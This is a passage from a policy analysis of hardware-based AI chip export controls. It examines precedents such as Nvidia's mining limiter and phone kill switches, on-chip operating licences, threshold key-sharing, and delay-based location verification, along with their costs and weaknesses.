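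Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, about four months after the main defeat of Nvidia's mining limit. The limit therefore reduced miners' earnings for much of the time it mattered. Nvidia only needed to make the cards less attractive to miners while supplies were short, whereas an export control would have to last as long as the chips were worth smuggling.

### Recognising a workload

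Ethereum mining was about as easy to detect as any workload could be. The network accepted only the answer to one published calculation, so every mining program had to run that calculation, even if the miner disguised the program.

AI developers have far more freedom than miners to change their computations. They choose a model's structure, the precision of its arithmetic and how to divide the work among chips, and can change any of these as long as the finished model is good. The matrix multiplications that dominate training are also used in running finished models and in scientific computing. When Nvidia announced the mining limit, it described its graphics processors as programmable and listed weather simulation, gene sequencing, deep learning and robotics among their uses. A detector that looks for one narrow pattern will miss a rearranged training run, and a broader one will slow down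 customers who are doing nothing wrong.

Sophos, a security company, described the mining limit as Nvidia trying to detect what code a customer was running and deliberately obstructing software that it thought was mining. Obstructing the wrong software would do far more harm in a data centre than on a gaming card.

A limit like Lite Hash Rate has to recognise the workload, slow it down and resist removal. The announcements of 2021 and 2022 show that the limit failed as a whole, but they do not prove that the detector was its weakest part.

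Licences that depend on how a customer uses a chip would face the same difficulty. O'Gara and colleagues list quantities a chip could meter for this purpose, including running time, energy, arithmetic operations and data moved to memory. Some of these mainly indicate how hard the chip is working. A weather model and a language model in training could use the same amount of electricity, so energy readings alone would not show which was running.

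Slowing the chip looks much easier. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, running calculations typical of language models, and restricted parts of its memory system one at a time. Cutting the capacity of a large shared cache to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80% while the model read its prompt, but had almost no effect while it wrote its answer. Making the cache eight times slower to respond reduced performance by 80% during writing and very little during reading. The extra circuitry would be negligible compared with the rest of the chip.

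These restrictions are selective because the two phases use memory differently. Other software that uses memory in a similar way would presumably slow down too, whatever its purpose. Ma and Forzani leave detection as a separate problem and suggest that a trusted authority outside the chip might provide the trigger. They also assume that an attacker cannot alter the chip's hardware. O'Gara and colleagues think that resistance to such workarounds needs more research.

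### Activation Lock and the theft figures

Activation Lock, which Apple introduced with iOS 7 in September 2013, links an iPhone to its owner's Apple account. A thief can erase the phone, but it must contact Apple's server to be set up again, and the server will not activate it without the owner's account details. The lock uses the activation step that every iPhone already had to go through, and it benefits the owner by making the phone less worth stealing.

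By June 2014, New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, and San Francisco's district attorney, George Gascón, had been pressing phone makers over theft for more than a year. In February 2014, Gascón and a state senator, Mark Leno, introduced a California bill to require a "kill switch". Minnesota passed a similar law first, in May, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Kill switch' tech cut iPhone thefts by 40 percent in San Francisco*. California's governor signed the bill in August, and the law covered all smartphones sold in the state, SC Magazine reports. The requirement took effect on 1 July 2015.

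By then, much of the industry had already added or announced locks. Samsung added one to certain Galaxy phones in April 2014, and Google and Microsoft announced plans for their own that June. Apple's lock was optional at first but became the default with iOS 8 in September 2014, PYMNTS reports. The law therefore spread a feature that the market leader had already shown to be practical. Nvidia has since rejected phone features such as remote wiping as a model for a kill switch in its chips, because it regards them as optional software that the user controls.

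Officials released theft figures in June 2014 and February 2015. The June figures, reported in Engadget's *Police say Apple's anti-theft switches have dramatically reduced iPhone thefts* (2014), compare the six months before Activation Lock with the six months after in London and San Francisco. The February figures, reported in *Cell phone thefts down sharply in SF, NY, London*, cover San Francisco and New York from January 2013 to December 2014.

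| City | iPhone robberies, June 2014 release | iPhone robberies, February 2015 release | All phones, February 2015 release |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | down 19% | down 25% | down 16% |
| San Francisco | down 38% | down 40% | down 27% |
| London | down 24% | – | monthly thefts down by half since September 2013 |

Schneiderman called the declines evidence that the strategy was making people safer. But robberies and thefts of all kinds in San Francisco also fell 22% from 2013 to 2014, according to CIO's *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction*. The 27% drop for smartphones was not much larger than that, though the 40% drop for iPhones was.

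iPhones did better than phones as a whole in both American cities, which is what we would expect if the lock deterred thieves. It is also what we would expect if thieves had started stealing other phones instead. Thefts of Samsung products rose after Apple introduced its lock, according to WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014), and Schneiderman himself said this suggested that "criminals have learned to target devices without available kill switches". Some of the fall in iPhone robberies may therefore be a transfer of victims. Even so, the fall in the totals for all phones suggests that displacement did not cancel the whole gain.

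The figures also combine iPhones that had the lock switched on with iPhones that did not, and for most of the period owners had to switch it on themselves. A better test would compare theft rates for locked and unlocked phones of the same model. The figures cannot measure the effect of California's law, since officials published the later set almost five months before the law took effect. Activation Lock probably did reduce iPhone theft, but the city figures do not show by how much.

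### Looted televisions and stolen tractors

In July 2021, during riots in South Africa, looters took televisions from a Samsung distribution centre at Cato Ridge, in KwaZulu-Natal. The following month, Samsung announced that it had activated a function to disable them. It described the function as a way to discourage a secondary market in stolen sets (Digital TV News, *TV Block Function implemented on Samsung TVs in South Africa*, 2021).

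When a Samsung television connects to the internet, the company's servers check its serial number against a list of stolen sets and disable it if it is listed, according to MyJoyOnline. Samsung said that the function was already loaded on all its televisions, so the company could also switch off sets that people had bought honestly. A customer whose set was blocked by mistake could have it restored by showing proof of purchase.

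Samsung confirmed that it had the function and had used it. According to Digital Trends' *Samsung reveals it can disable stolen TVs remotely*, the company did not disclose how many sets the looters took, so readers cannot tell from the announcement what share it disabled. The block does not work on a set that never goes online, though Stuff points out that most need a connection during initial setup.

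Samsung could also work out which serial numbers to block, because the televisions were stolen from its own warehouse. Chip exporters often lack this advantage, because the maker may not know that anything is wrong when a buyer lies about where AI chips are going. Unlike an operating licence, a list of stolen goods leaves every unlisted device working.

The evidence for the best-known case of remote disablement is much thinner. *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* (Fylyppov and Lister, CNN, May 2022) reported that Russian troops had emptied Agrotek, a dealership in occupied Melitopol that sold John Deere farm equipment, and shipped machinery to Chechnya, more than 700 miles away. When the machines arrived, the thieves could not use them because someone had locked them remotely. Someone had also used the machines' GPS to track them to the village of Zakhan Yurt.

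CNN's source was an unnamed Ukrainian businessman in the area. DW and several trade publications repeated the story, but they relied on CNN, so their articles add little evidence. Some details also changed as the story was repeated. Farm Equipment wrote that thieves took 27 machines worth almost $5 million and that some of them went to Chechnya. According to DTN's *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted* (2022), all 27 went there.

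It is also unclear who locked the machines. Farm Equipment says the dealership did it, while The Drive noted that the various reports did not say who was responsible. John Deere can control some functions of its machines wirelessly, which makes the story plausible. But nobody in these accounts inspected the machines in Chechnya, and the accounts do not establish how many were locked or whether they stayed locked.

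## Proposals for operating licences on AI chips, 2023 to 2026

An AI chip with an operating licence stops working unless it keeps receiving permission to run. A remote lock would instead have to send the chip an "off" signal, and a smuggler could block the signal by keeping the chip offline. Samsung's lock on looted televisions had the same weakness, because it could disable a set only if the set went online. Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection.

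### Shavit's inspections

The idea of operating licences grew out of work on a different problem, detecting violations after the fact. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for governments to check whether a company or another country has trained a large AI model in breach of agreed rules. At random moments, the chip's firmware pauses the work and saves a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from the chip's memory, along with a hash of them. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including its data and settings. Inspectors later pick chips at random, read the hashes, and check that the developer's records account for them.

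Inspectors do not have to visit every chip. Suppose a forbidden run takes *H* operations and lasts *T* days, on chips that each perform *a* operations a day. It needs at least *H*/(*aT*) chips. If *C* chips exist in total and each saves *f* copies a day on average, the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the run is

*q* = (*H*/*aTC*) × (1 − e^(−*fT*))

and inspectors who examine *s* chips catch the run with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*s*.

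Shavit applied this to a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a run of 10^25 FLOP. With one copy saved every ten days on average, *q* is about 1 in 8,000. For a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days, inspectors would have to examine about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

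The scheme depends on a complete directory of who owns which chips, and on owners letting inspectors in or sending their chips for inspection. Neither the directory nor the inspections would deal with chips that a smuggler has already hidden. Shavit also left open the hard problem of proving that a developer's training records are genuine without repeating the whole training run.

One version of Shavit's design came close to a licence. In that version, the chip sends each hash to a trusted server and cannot resume work until the server acknowledges it. Shavit included this step to secure the record, but it would also let whoever runs the server stop the chip by withholding the acknowledgement.

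### Two proposals in January 2024

The January 2024 CNAS report proposed enforcing rules on AI chips through licences. Every high-performance data-centre AI chip would have a hardened security module, which would check that the chip's firmware was valid and up to date and, where the rules required a licence, that the licence was current. If either check failed, the module would stop the chip from operating. Unlike an iPhone owner, its owner would have to install every firmware update to keep using the chip.

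The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically. CNAS suggested withholding it from owners who had obtained the chip in violation of an export agreement or who refused a legally required check. Licensing could therefore be used to make owners cooperate with the reporting and location mechanisms.

CNAS estimated that leading chip firms could close the technical gaps in 18 months to four years, and expected physical security to be the hardest part. Counting from publication, the firms would finish between mid-2025 and January 2028, but the estimate assumed that they would put in the effort. To persuade them, CNAS wanted the Commerce Department to promise access to export markets in return for specific security features. For example, the department could relax its presumption against sales to lower-risk customers in China.

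The same month, Kulp and colleagues proposed a similar scheme, called "offline licensing", in a working paper on technical features that might exempt chips from export controls. The paper was published by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. They compared the scheme with Intel On Demand, a feature-licensing scheme that Intel has since apparently dropped. According to Ansari, a chip whose licence had expired under RAND's scheme would fall to 1% of its normal performance.

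### How a licence works

Neither report specified a design in detail. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, did so for the simplest version that might work, and the 2025 paper moved the same idea into the silicon. The two differ in some details, but a licence that uses a fresh random number works like this:

1. The chip generates a random number *n* and outputs it with the chip's identifier. The owner sends both to the licensing authority.
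2. The authority checks whether this owner is supposed to have that chip. If so, it signs a licence containing the identifier, *n* and an allowance *A*, which is the amount of work the chip may do.
3. The owner loads the licence onto the chip. The chip verifies the signature with the authority's public key and confirms that the identifier and *n* are its own. It then adds *A* to its remaining allowance and discards *n*.
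4. The chip subtracts from the allowance as it works. At zero it stops, or slows down, until it receives another licence.

Suppose the authority measures the allowance in FLOP and wants it to last a month. Shavit gives an H100's maximum speed as about 10^15 FLOP a second, and a chip doing real work averages less. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, a chip running for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, performs

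4 × 10^14 × 2.6 × 10^6 ≈ 10^21 FLOP.

A monthly allowance is therefore about 10^21 FLOP. A chip running at its theoretical maximum speed would use this up in less than 12 days, so the authority would have to allow for busy customers or let them renew early.

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A training run of that size would use 10,000 monthly allowances. The authority would know how many allowances it had issued, but not whether the chips had trained one model together or run thousands of unrelated jobs.

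Petrie's firmware design counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long the chip has been in use. The paper's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about a week at 1.5 to 2 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for such chips.

### Working offline without reusing licences

A licensed chip does not need to contact the authority until its allowance runs low. Even then the chip can stay offline, because the request and the licence are small files that the owner can carry to another computer. Petrie suggests email or a web portal for data centres that keep their chips off the internet. The owner could delay or destroy a licence in transit, but could not increase the allowance without invalidating the signature. Because the chip counts its own work, the owner cannot extend a licence by setting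 a clock back.

A licence cannot be reused, because the chip discards the random number *n* once it has accepted the licence, and the same file will not match the next number. The file will not work on another chip either. Switching the power off and on does not allow reuse, because the chip restarts with an allowance of zero and a new number.

Petrie's preferred firmware design uses numbered licences instead. The chip records the highest licence number it has used and rejects any licence whose number is not higher. An owner can then store several licences in advance, so the chip does not have to request one every time it starts. But the record must be kept where the owner cannot restore an earlier version. With ordinary flash memory, an owner could copy the contents, use a licence, and then restore the copy so that the licence looked unused.

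Fuses inside the chip, which can each change only once, would solve this, but Petrie guesses that only tens or hundreds are free. If each licence used one fuse, 100 spare fuses would last just over eight years with monthly licences and less than two with weekly ones. Restarts would use them up sooner, because the chip loses the unused part of a licence when the power goes off.

An owner could also hoard numbered licences in case the authority stopped issuing them. To prevent this, Petrie proposes that the authority grant more licences only after the chip attests that it has used its earlier ones.

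### Firmware on chips already sold

The firmware design is attractive because it could be ready quickly. In April 2024 Petrie roughly estimated three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version, and thought that existing chips could support licensing within a year. The firmware is probably simpler to build than Nvidia's mining limit, because it does not have to recognise what the customer is running. Nvidia's public description of the H100 mentions secure boot and protection against reverting to old firmware. Petrie infers from this that the chip has the necessary security features, though it is unclear how much protected memory it has left for recording licences.

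It is harder to get the firmware onto chips that people already own. The update gives owners no benefit and stops them from running the chip without permission. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. These incentives might work on a large cloud company, but not on a smuggler, who has no warranty and does not apply for approval. Licensing would therefore mainly affect chips sold with the firmware installed, not those already smuggled into China.

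The design is also only as secure as its firmware, and an owner who benefits from a flaw can refuse the update that fixes it. Petrie accepts that physical attacks are possible too, but expects them to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

### Thousands of checks on one chip

A firmware lock may have a single weak point that gives an attacker control of the whole chip. Petrie proposed in 2025 to build thousands of small "security blocks" into the silicon instead. Each block generates its own random number, verifies its own licence and tracks its own remaining allowance. It also performs a small function that the chip needs to work, such as directing data left or right according to the first digit of an address. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops performing that function and the chip's calculations fail.

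Petrie argues that an attacker would have to defeat thousands of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them, which reverses the usual situation in computer security, where an attacker needs to succeed only once. This holds for someone who alters a chip one circuit at a time, but not for someone who finds a flaw in a design that all the blocks share or steals the key that signs their licences. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs on each chip, including some that use different cryptography and some that use none.

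The circuitry takes up little of the chip. Checking a signature needs about 9,000 logic gates, at four transistors each, and Petrie rounds the total for a block up to 40,000 transistors. For 10,000 blocks that is

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors,

which is 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The arithmetic is right, but it gives a share of transistors, and Petrie treats this as a share of the chip's area. It leaves out the connections that carry random numbers and licences to and from every block. Petrie acknowledges that the blocks could complicate the chip's physical layout.

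Petrie's estimate that a chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers is also too low for the largest version of the design. Each number is 16 bytes long, so 10 kilobytes is enough for about 600 blocks, while the largest version has 10,000 blocks and would need 160 kilobytes. Either amount is small, but as Petrie notes, the owner of an isolated data centre might object to any regular output that looks random, since it could conceal stolen data.

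### What anyone has built

Neither of Petrie's papers reports a prototype. The components of a licence system are familiar, since the H100 already has secure boot and usage counters, and verifying a signature is routine. But nobody has publicly shown that a licence system on an AI chip can withstand a prolonged attack by an owner with a laboratory. In April 2026, Ansari rated both hardware off-switches and remote disablement as needing research and development. Representative Bill Foster has nonetheless planned a licensing bill in Congress.

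A related project, on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), has produced a demonstration. A FlexHEG adds a second processor to the AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, to check whether the chip's work complies with a set of rules. Under the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), any technically workable bypass, even through sophisticated physical tampering, must permanently disable the device, and decision-makers must be able to change the rules without new hardware. One possible rule is to require an operating licence. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) discusses others, such as requiring a model to undergo evaluations.

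According to *Can hardware save us from software*, a post on the forum LessWrong, FlexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024, and an early prototype was successfully demonstrated that month. It adds that the technology was not ready for deployment and that no FlexHEG projects were active when the post was written. The demonstration also provides little evidence that the technology meets the memo's first requirement, which only determined attackers can test.

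### Heim's doubts

Lennart Heim, a co-author of the RAND paper, argued in 2024 that people should temper their enthusiasm for hardware-enabled mechanisms, partly because software or firmware might be enough for a given policy. According to Ansari, a broader review of computing power and AI governance that Heim also co-wrote described hardware-based remote enforcement as "highly speculative" and "unproven".

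The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, takes a different view of software, though it was not replying to Heim directly. IFP argues that these controls are hard to make secure enough unless the security extends into the hardware, because otherwise there are many cheap ways to tamper with them. It considers purely cryptographic methods worth pursuing but far too expensive for AI at present.

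Both views can be right, because they may concern different owners. A cloud company that wants to keep its export privileges has little reason to attack a control, so software may well be enough, but a smuggler who can replace the software will do so. Petrie's firmware design falls between the two approaches, since it needs no new hardware but relies on security features already in the chip.

Advocates of remote enforcement have mostly responded to the harder objection, that it is unproven, by asking for research. A December paper, CNAS (2024), proposed direct funding and a commercial incentive. The Commerce Department would define a set of security and governance features, and exported chips with these features would be exempt from new restrictions. This might get the features built, but if officials grant the exemption before anyone has tested the features properly, they will give up a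 working restriction in return for a lock that may fail.

### When the lock works

A reliable lock can also harm people it was not meant to stop, most simply by accident. In the embedded design, every block has an allowance of zero when the chip powers on, so after a power cut a data centre would need new licences for every chip before it could resume work. For network failures, Petrie suggests issuing licences that last for days and preparing other ways to deliver them, such as satellite links or storage devices carried by hand. Longer licences do not help a chip that has lost power. Numbered licences stored in advance would help, but an owner could hoard them.

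The authority could also lose its private key. If an attacker or an accident destroyed every copy, nobody could issue another licence, and every chip that depended on the key would permanently stop working. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places to reduce this risk, though each backup gives thieves another target.

A thief who copied the authority's private key could make unlimited valid licences. The authority might not notice, because chips would accept the forged licences without contacting it. In the firmware design, the maker could issue an update that replaces the authority's public key, though owners using forged licences would avoid installing it. In the embedded design, the public key is fixed in the silicon and nobody can change it. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would not unlock them all.

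The key holder may also stop renewing licences because a government orders it to, much as Apple removed apps when governments demanded it. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, since it would concentrate geopolitical leverage in a way that many states would refuse to accept.

Petrie thinks chipmakers should not decide who gets a licence, because they have a conflict of interest and might, for example, want to avoid bad publicity from refusing customers. They could still distribute licences that a regulator had signed. That arrangement keeps commercial motives out of the decision but puts a regulator in direct control of customers' machines. Foreign buyers might then look for chips without the lock. That would defeat one of CNAS's aims in promoting on-chip controls, which was to avoid driving customers and partner countries away from American technology.

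### Sharing the key

Petrie proposes guarding against theft by giving keys to several independent parties and having the chip accept a licence only if enough of them have signed it. The 2024 paper gives a two-thirds requirement as an example. A similar arrangement could make coercion harder if the parties were in different countries. Ansari describes proposals that would require approval from all or a majority of a group of governments.

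If a licence needs signatures from *k* of *n* key holders, a thief has to obtain *k* keys to forge a licence. But *n* − *k* + 1 holders can block all licences by refusing to sign.

| Signatures required | Keys needed to forge a licence | Refusals needed to stop all licences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |

Requiring more signatures from the same group of key holders makes a licence harder to forge but a shutdown easier. If every government had to sign, any one of them could switch off everyone's chips by refusing, and a fire that destroyed a government's only key would have the same effect. Adding key holders can make both forgery and shutdown harder, but only if the holders are independent. If five agencies of one government held the keys, that would protect against theft, but the government could still forge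 licences or shut down the chips itself.

Shared control would also require every signatory to approve licences quickly. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. People could not review requests at that rate, so each party would have to automate its approval and keep its key on an always-available machine, where it is more exposed than in a vault. With one monthly licence per chip, as the firmware design would allow, the million chips would need about 33,000 licences a day. Officials could then review customers instead of individual requests, but a chip diverted just after renewal might run for another month.

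According to Ansari, no prototype of shared control over AI training exists, and its designers have not answered several questions, including who chooses the signatories and what happens when one does not respond. If chips keep running without a response, that signatory loses its veto. If they stop, a government can shut down data centres abroad by not responding, and claim that its server was broken.

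## Verifying where a chip is, from the 2024 design to Nvidia's 2026 requirement

Whoever signs an operating licence has to decide whether the chip is still where its export licence allows it to be. Location verification would give them evidence that doesn't depend on the owner's word, since a smuggler would lie. It would also be useful for chips without a lock, because officials could use it to choose which data centres to inspect.

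Several later proposals build on *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Locating a chip that could be anywhere in the world is hard, and the paper left several problems unsolved. Showing that a chip is outside China is easier, and Brass and Aarne thought this ability was probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible.

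### Satellite signals and internet addresses

A GPS receiver can find its position to within about 3 metres in good conditions, but walls and metal racks inside a data centre obstruct the satellites' signals. Civilian GPS signals are also unencrypted, so anybody with the right transmitter can imitate them. IAPS cites researchers who faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment, and a team from the University of Texas at Austin that used fake signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course while its instruments showed nothing wrong.

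GPS signals can be faked, so a chip with a GPS receiver could put a valid signature on a false position. Encrypted satellite signals would be harder to fake, but the existing ones are for military use, and IAPS thinks an attacker might still be able to record and replay them.

Internet addresses are no better. Databases match them to countries, but an owner in China can send traffic through an intermediary in Malaysia, and the verifier will see the Malaysian address. Methods that rely on nearby mobile masts or Wi-Fi have a similar weakness, and one attack on them cost less than $120. IAPS judges that such methods would probably be good enough for checking a company that is very worried about being caught, but not anyone with a moderate or strong incentive to cheat.

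### Timing a signed reply

Delay-based verification measures how long a chip takes to answer a message, or "ping". Companies already use pings to check which country their data is in, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*.

Suppose a chip's registered home is a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore. The chipmaker runs a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, in Singapore. The check works like this:

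1. The landmark server sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the signature.
3. The landmark server stops the timer and verifies the signature, so it knows that the reply came from something holding that chip's key.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

If *t* is the round-trip time and *v* is the speed of the signal, the distance *d* satisfies

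*d* ≤ *v* × *t*/2.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km a millisecond. If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is within

200 × 4/2 = 400 km

of the server. At the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km a millisecond, the limit is 600 km. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a signal would need at least 26 milliseconds to go there and back through fibre, and more than 17 even in a straight line through a vacuum. A chip in Shenzhen could not have answered in 4.

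The server does the timing, so nobody has to trust the chip's clock. Any time the chip spends computing its signature counts as travel time, which can make the chip seem further away than it is but never closer.

A circle with a 400 km radius around Singapore also covers part of Sumatra, so the reply doesn't prove that the chip is in Kuala Lumpur, or even in Malaysia. A landmark server in Penang would give another circle, and the chip would have to be where the two overlap. One circle may be enough to show that the chip is outside China, but a licence that names a particular data centre requires a more precise location.

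Most AI chips cannot handle the network exchange themselves. In an unsigned, undated implementation plan, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the server's main processor passes the messages along. The owner controls that processor, so the design must let it relay the chip's signatures but not produce them. The owner also has to open the data centre's firewall to the landmark servers, so the check depends on some cooperation from the owner.

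### Why a late reply proves little

A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is near the server it is answering, because no signal can travel faster than light. The owner can delay the reply, but that only enlarges the circle in which the chip could be. A smuggler in Shenzhen therefore cannot make a chip appear to be close to Singapore by adding delay.

A chip that is where its owner says it is can also reply slowly, because cables do not run in straight lines and network operators choose routes for commercial reasons as well as for speed. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km to cover a distance of 7,500 km. It also found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. At fibre speed, a signal could reach a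 chip 35,600 km away and return in 356 milliseconds, so a delay that long does not rule out any location on Earth.

IAPS tested the idea with real network timings and a hypothetical landmark server in Osaka. A message from Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds one way, so the chip sending it would have to be within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. A message from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 km. A chip with that timing could be in China or in many other places, and IAPS would have officials investigate further.

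These limits assume that the signal went through fibre. A radio or laser link could carry it almost 50% faster, so a cautious verifier might use the speed of light in a vacuum instead. But the limit for the Tokyo chip would then be 1,400 km. Shanghai is slightly closer than that to Osaka, so the chip would fail the check without having moved. When IAPS experimented with real timings, it concluded that chips in their declared locations would often fail the stricter version, perhaps more than half the time.

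Even if only 1% of chips that are where they should be failed the check each day, a fleet of 100,000 would produce 1,000 false alarms daily. Repeating the check helps, because congestion comes and goes. The unsigned plan proposes taking about 20 measurements in a row and keeping only the fastest. Delay can only add to the time, so the fastest reply gives the tightest limit on the chip's distance. The plan would then flag a chip only after suspicious results over hours or days.

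Repeating the measurement doesn't help if a chip's traffic always takes a roundabout route. That chip needs a closer landmark server or a better connection to one. IAPS therefore recommends more servers in East Asia, parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe, where permitted and restricted countries are close together.

IAPS also suggests that chips could shut down or slow down when a check fails. That would be reckless with these error rates, but a late reply is a good reason to ask the owner for an explanation or send an inspector.

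### Relayed replies and stolen keys

A smuggler might leave a decoy at the registered address and move the real chip to China. If the decoy forwards each challenge to the chip and relays the signed reply, the signal still has to travel to China and back, so the reply arrives late. A private fibre line can avoid much of the delay of the ordinary internet, but it cannot reduce the travel time below the physical minimum for that distance.

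The protection this gives depends on geography. A round trip between Singapore and Shenzhen takes at least 26 milliseconds through fibre, which is easy to distinguish from 4 milliseconds. Gdańsk in Poland is about 100 km from Kaliningrad in Russia, so a round trip takes 1 millisecond, which ordinary network variation could hide. A centralised register of chips would make cheating harder, because the smuggler would need chips whose registered location is close to their real one.

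Systems that estimate a chip's position are easier to mislead than those that estimate only a maximum distance. IAPS cites a 2010 study in which added delays moved the estimated position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. In another study, an attacker who controlled a third of the landmark servers could move the estimate by about 700 km. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) describes a protocol designed to withstand some dishonest servers.

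The more serious threat is that somebody extracts the chip's private key. A decoy in Kuala Lumpur could then sign the replies itself and send them on time while the chip works in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that the Nvidia security features that hold these keys were not designed to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that location checks need only a chip that can reliably prove its identity, but that stronger physical protection of the key would make the checks much more trustworthy.

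Tee and Happel propose to identify chips without keys. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between chips of the same model. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses differences in timing as a chip's identity. Tee and Happel's program instead makes the parts of a chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed forms a fingerprint. Each random number given to the program produces a different fingerprint, so a smuggler could not reuse an old one. The maker would record a set of fingerprints before selling the chip, and landmark servers would later request one of them.

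In a test on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better of two runs raised this to 100% (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%). Telling 24 chips apart is much easier than telling a million apart, and Tee and Happel have not yet shown that the fingerprints stay the same as chips age, move and change temperature.

The fingerprint is also slow, taking about 2.9 seconds per run. An owner who made the program run 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide the round-trip delay between Singapore and Shenzhen. Tee and Happel recognise this risk. It is better to time how long the chip takes to sign a random number with a key, as long as the key stays in the chip.

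### Demonstrations and their accuracy

The components needed for a signed reply already exist. Intel's documentation (2026) describes remote attestation for Nvidia's H100 and its newer B200. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that engineers have demonstrated location checks on H100 chips, using Google's Cloud Run for the landmark servers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) calls the H100 prototype "rudimentary".

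The demonstrations show that an H100 can respond to a timed challenge. Neither account gives an accuracy figure, so we don't know how often a chip in its declared location would fail or one that had been moved would pass.

Other studies have measured how accurately timing can locate ordinary computers on the internet. Sheng and colleagues located them to within 100 km across a large fraction of the area they tested, mainly in the United States. IAPS cites a median error below 10 km where landmark servers were plentiful. These results may not carry over to countries with fewer landmark servers and less direct connections, including some where smuggling is a concern.

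### The cost of a landmark network

In 2024 IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It expected the system to need several dozen landmark servers at most, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those prices, 50 servers would cost between $375,000 and $1.1 million over three years.

Later IAPS estimates are higher. Transformer reports an estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Avellar and Grunewald give the same range and add less than $1 million to develop the firmware.

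Even the highest estimate, $12.5 million, would buy only about 30 of the servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia, which cost $350,000 to $450,000 each in customs data that SemiAnalysis collected. The estimates exclude the cost of investigators to follow up suspicious replies, and a cheap network with few servers would give those investigators more false alarms to check.

### Pings, inspections and returned chips

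In a report for IAPS, Avellar and Grunewald compare pings with other checks that could be ready in about a year. The ratings in the table are theirs, and the last column follows from how each check works.

| Check | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Works on a chip in storage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Low | Not invasive | Only on paper |
| Inspection on site | High | Invasive | Yes |
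| Inspection by fixed camera | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup | Yes, where there is a camera |
| Random return of chips | High | Relatively invasive | Yes |
| Timed replies | High | Not invasive | No |

These ratings are judgements, not measured detection rates. The "high" rating for timed replies is generous, because nobody has yet used the method to enforce export controls.

Chips that are switched off cannot respond to a ping, and a smuggler who diverts a shipment before it reaches the data centre may never connect the chips to a landmark server. A missing response is suspicious only if someone knows when and where the chips should have come online, which again requires a register. Avellar and Grunewald would use pings as a continuous first check and send inspectors when something looks wrong.

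Inspectors can also be fooled. In the Super Micro case, associates of the company allegedly put real serial numbers on dummy servers, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of the people they meet and confirm that the equipment works. A stronger test would be to switch on a chip and request a signed attestation, which a dummy with a genuine serial number could not produce because it has no key.

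BIS, the agency that enforces the export rules, could also check chips without a visit by requesting random returns. It would choose serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. If a smuggler has taken a share *p* of the chips at a site, the chance that *s* random requests include at least one missing chip is about 1 − (1 − *p*)^*s*. With a tenth of the chips missing, 30 requests would have about a 96% chance of including one.

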